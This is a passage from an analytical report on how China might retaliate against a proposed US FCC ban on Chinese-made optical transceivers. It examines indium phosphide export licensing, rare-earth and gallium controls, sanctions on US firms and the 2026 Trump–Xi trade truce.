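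Neither China's foreign ministry nor its commerce ministry seems to have commented specifically on transceivers. The foreign ministry statement at the end of Guancha's August story is an older, general reply about US blacklists. The commerce ministry's silence matters more, because that ministry issues China's export licenses.

The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily attacked the plan in a commentary, which is not a government position. *Banning New Chinese-made Optical Transceivers Is a Blunder* (2026) argues that US firms could not quickly replace Chinese modules, as American technology companies also argue.

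### What China did after the July listings

China's response to the FCC's July 28 listing of robots and inverters is the best guide to how it might react to a transceiver ban. The next day Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, promised "all measures necessary", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*. On July 30 the Commerce Ministry said more explicitly that China would "resolutely" take countermeasures if Washington persisted.

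The ministry also complained that the FCC's measures appeared non-discriminatory but in substance targeted Chinese companies. It could make the same complaint about a transceiver entry that covered all foreign modules but exempted most non-Chinese suppliers, so neutral wording probably wouldn't soften Beijing's reaction.

China acted on August 5, eight days after the listing. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes the main measures:

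- Officials would strictly review each export to the United States of controlled drones, drone parts and related technology.
- Nobody in China could do business with Compliance Testing LLC, an American company accused of helping the FCC, or with six US entities accused of helping with sanctions over Xinjiang.
- US-based certification bodies could no longer carry out follow-up factory inspections for China's compulsory product certificate.
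- The Commerce Ministry opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers that run foreign software.

These measures were much milder than the language that preceded them. Beijing did not touch its most powerful tools, the controls on critical minerals. The ministry called the package generally restrained.

Beijing was slower to retaliate than the eight-day gap suggests. The ministry said it was responding to a series of FCC actions, including the drone and router listings. Until then it had apparently only protested the drone listing, which would mean it waited more than seven months to retaliate. The immediate trigger may instead have been the US Department of Homeland Security's decision to put more than 40 Chinese entities on a forced-labor blacklist on July 31, a day after the two countries' trade negotiators spoke by video.

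The package came out the day after Reuters revealed the transceiver plan, but the ministry's detailed list of complaints didn't mention transceivers. It did warn that China would take further countermeasures if the United States introduced new restrictions, and a transceiver ban would clearly be one.

The ministry made a similar threat on October 30, after the FCC voted to stop recognizing testing laboratories in China from December 2028, as Global Times' *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs* (2026) reports. Ten days later, the ministry extended its trade truce with Washington.

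### Which measures are in force

China imposed several of its trade restrictions in 2024 and 2025, then suspended some of them under the truce. Some of the restrictions apply to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export licensing for indium phosphide | In force since February 2025 |
| Export licensing for seven rare earths | In force since April 2025 |
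| Controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods containing Chinese ones | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Near-total ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force since December 2024 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 named US entities | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
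| August 2026 sanctions and drone export reviews | In force, with no known suspension |
| Investigation of printers and copiers | Opened in August 2026, with no known result |

### Indium phosphide

American technology companies warned the White House that China could respond to a transceiver ban by banning exports of indium phosphide. The companies oppose the transceiver ban, so they have an interest in making retaliation sound likely. No Chinese official is known to have threatened an export ban, but China could impose one without a new law.

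Silicon hardly emits light, so makers of fast modules need another material for their lasers, such as indium phosphide. A supplier combines indium, mostly a by-product of zinc refining, with phosphorus, grows the compound into a large crystal and slices the crystal into discs called substrates. A laser maker then deposits thin layers of related compounds on each disc. These layers grow with few defects because the spacing of their atoms matches that of indium phosphide. More than half of the optical chips in high-speed transceivers start from indium phosphide substrates, according to *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026).

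China's share of the supply depends on the stage of production. It produced 70% of the world's indium in 2024, report Chen and Mo (2026), in *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*. Its share of substrates is lower. Japan's Sumitomo Electric and the Californian company AXT together make almost 80% of them, and another Japanese company, JX Advanced Metals, makes about 10%. AXT is the smaller of the top two, so its share must be below 40%, but most of its production is in China. Even if all of it were, and Chinese companies made everything that these three don't, China's share would be at most:

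40% + 10% = 50%

That is far from a monopoly, but not all of the other half is for sale. A person in the Chinese industry told Chen and Mo that Sumitomo uses much of its output itself. AXT is a major supplier to Coherent, one of the American companies whose modules would have to replace Chinese ones.

China's Commerce Ministry has required a license to export indium phosphide since February 2025. The controls also cover production technology and two indium compounds that laser makers use to grow the layers of a laser. A company that buys its substrates in Japan could therefore still depend on Chinese licenses for other materials. Individual licenses last up to one year and general licenses up to three, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Optics Technology Pens USD601 Million InP Substrates Supply Deal* (2026).

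AXT's Chinese subsidiary received its first permits in June 2025, four months after the controls began. By June 2026, the average price of a six-inch wafer had risen 250% to $5,000.

Laser makers can probably afford the wafers. If each wafer yielded 10,000 working lasers (an illustrative figure), the substrate would cost 50 cents per laser. Losing the supply would be a bigger problem, because they can't make the lasers without the wafers.

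Beijing has since relaxed its licensing somewhat. It started approving a new batch of exports in late May, but suppliers said the relief was limited (Han, 2026, *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply*). By late August, suppliers reported some further easing but still a severe shortage (Liu, 2026, *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand*).

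A cut-off would do the most harm while American companies are trying to expand. Coherent planned to double its indium phosphide capacity in Texas during 2026 and more than double it again by the end of 2027. Lumentum had sold its output through 2028, an analyst told Chen and Mo. More laser production requires more substrates, and a new substrate plant usually takes two to three years to start up.

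Two of the three main American module makers are increasing their dependence on China. In early November, Applied Optoelectronics agreed to buy substrates from a Chinese supplier for five years, at a cost of $194 million in the first year. Days later, Coherent signed a letter of intent to buy at least $601 million worth of substrates over three years for its plants in Switzerland and Sweden. Coherent and its supplier still had to settle export licensing, Yicai Global reports.

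China could use those licenses to retaliate without announcing a ban. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge Group told Chen and Mo that Beijing could "slow or condition" exports of the materials that optical modules need. Beijing would probably prefer this to a formal cut-off, because it could easily reverse the delays and deny that they were deliberate.

### Rare earths and other minerals

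Rare earths give China more power over the United States in general, but they are less relevant to transceivers. Two of the seven elements that already need licenses, dysprosium and terbium, are used in strong magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

The suspended controls cover holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. Erbium matters most to optics because it amplifies light in long-distance fiber links, but connections inside a data center rarely need amplifiers. The controls would also apply to goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. Reviving the controls would harm manufacturers in many countries, which seems out of proportion to a US ban on new models of one component.

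Tom's Hardware cites rare earths as proof that Chinese retaliation works. It says Beijing banned rare-earth exports to the United States in 2025 in response to a US ban on chip-design software, and the White House then backed down. The order of events is wrong, because China introduced its first rare-earth controls in April 2025 and the software restrictions came in late May. The April controls were also a licensing requirement, not a complete ban, but they did give Beijing bargaining power.

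Gallium and germanium matter more to optics. Many cheap short-range modules use gallium arsenide lasers, and fiber makers add germanium to the glass core. In December 2024 China said in a notice, quoted by its state media, that it would in principle refuse licenses to export either metal to the United States and would pursue anyone in another country who passed them on. The Commerce Ministry has suspended this part of the notice until January 27.

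If China cut off indium phosphide, it could copy the rule on third countries. Coherent's European plants would then offer little protection, because they couldn't legally pass Chinese substrates on to Texas. The notice's ban on exports to US military users remains in force and applies to all dual-use goods, including indium phosphide.

### Sanctions and foreign equipment

China could also punish individual American companies. According to the published text, it based its August order against Compliance Testing on its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and accused the company of assisting and supporting the FCC. Beijing could make the same accusation against a transceiver maker that campaigned for a ban. Such an order might have little effect on a company with no business in China, but Coherent makes some of its modules there.

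China could also revive its suspended export ban on 16 US entities. For now, exporters can apply for licenses to supply them, and the Commerce Ministry says it will approve applications that meet its rules.

China could most directly imitate the FCC by keeping American equipment out of its data centers. It took a similar step in 2023, when its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, after a security review. No similar limit tied to the transceiver plan has come to light.

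China's printer investigation could become a model for an investigation of American network equipment. It defines foreign system software as drivers and embedded software that foreign people or organizations develop, test or maintain. The firmware in an American switch or transceiver would fit that definition. Investigators will also consider how foreign governments' policies affect China's security, so they could openly take US restrictions into account.

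A Chinese ban on American transceivers alone would achieve little, because Chinese makers already dominate the Chinese market. A ban on American switches or networking chips would cost US companies more. But Innolight and Eoptolink buy their fastest signal processors from Broadcom and Marvell, so Beijing would have to exempt those chips or damage its own exporters.

### The 2026 summits and the trade truce

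The truce dates from a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in South Korea in autumn 2025. They met three more times in 2026, in Beijing on May 14 and 15, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. Neither the Beijing nor the Washington meeting is known to have produced a commitment to avoid new technology restrictions.

Coherent's chief executive joined Trump's delegation to the Beijing summit partly to raise the delays in licensing indium phosphide exports, and trade negotiators had discussed the issue in Seoul beforehand, Chen and Mo report. China started approving the new batch of exports later that month, so the talks may have helped. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety while trade talks continued, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

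The Commerce Ministry nevertheless says that the FCC's actions violate an "important consensus" between Trump and Xi. In its August and October statements, the ministry doesn't identify any promise that the FCC has broken. The FCC listed robots and inverters less than eleven weeks after the Beijing summit, and voted on Chinese laboratories about five weeks after Xi's visit to Washington. If Trump made a private promise, the administration evidently doesn't think it covers the FCC.

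Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen a day after AsiaOne reprinted Reuters' story that the transceiver plan was advancing. The meeting ended without tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new US curbs on AI chips to test the relationship.

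On November 9, a day before the truce was due to lapse, China extended its main suspensions by only two months while it negotiated a lasting deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). If the FCC published a transceiver ban in late December, Beijing could retaliate just by letting the suspensions expire on January 10. American officials who want to keep the truce therefore have a reason to delay the ban until the two sides agree on another extension or a lasting deal.

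### Whether China would retaliate

China would probably respond to a published ban. It retaliated for the earlier FCC listings, and it has explicitly threatened to do so again. Another package of limited sanctions and investigations seems much more likely than cutting off supplies of indium phosphide.

A cut-off would benefit Beijing in some ways. It would slow American laser production and so prolong any transceiver shortage, which would increase the pressure on Washington to exempt Chinese modules. It would also leave more substrates for Chinese laser makers.

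Cutting off substrate supplies would also hurt Chinese module makers. Zhou calls China "both chokeholder and a sufferer" in this industry. Innolight and Eoptolink buy many of their fastest lasers from Lumentum and Coherent. If those two American companies ran out of substrates, their Chinese customers would soon run short of lasers.

The Chinese companies also have a lot of American business left to lose. A ban would reportedly let them keep selling existing models. If US hyperscalers account for 60% of Innolight's revenue, as Cignal AI's estimate suggests, its third-quarter sales to them were about:

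$4.17 billion × 0.60 = $2.5 billion

The new substrate deals with Coherent and Applied Optoelectronics are worth far less, roughly $100 million a quarter combined, so China would lose little money by giving them up. But if China cut off these supplies, the FCC might respond by stopping imports of older Chinese modules as well. It could do so in about three months if it moved as fast as it did against older Huawei equipment.

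The exemption for existing models gives Beijing a good reason to keep its response small at first, because Chinese companies would still have American sales to protect. That reason would weaken as those models became obsolete and sales fell. But China's hold on indium phosphide could weaken too. If companies outside China started building substrate plants in early 2027, they would open in 2029 or 2030.

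A ban limited to 3.2-terabit modules would make strong retaliation even less attractive at first, because Chinese exporters would lose almost nothing before 2028. It would probably still antagonize Beijing, although Reuters suggested that this threshold could avoid doing so. The Commerce Ministry objected immediately to the FCC's laboratory rule, even though it won't take effect until December 2028. But China then extended the truce, and it might again do little more than complain.

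The threshold could also just postpone the conflict. American companies would need large numbers of lasers for their own 3.2-terabit modules in 2028 and 2029, probably before many new substrate plants had opened. Chinese restrictions on indium phosphide could do them more harm at that point than now.
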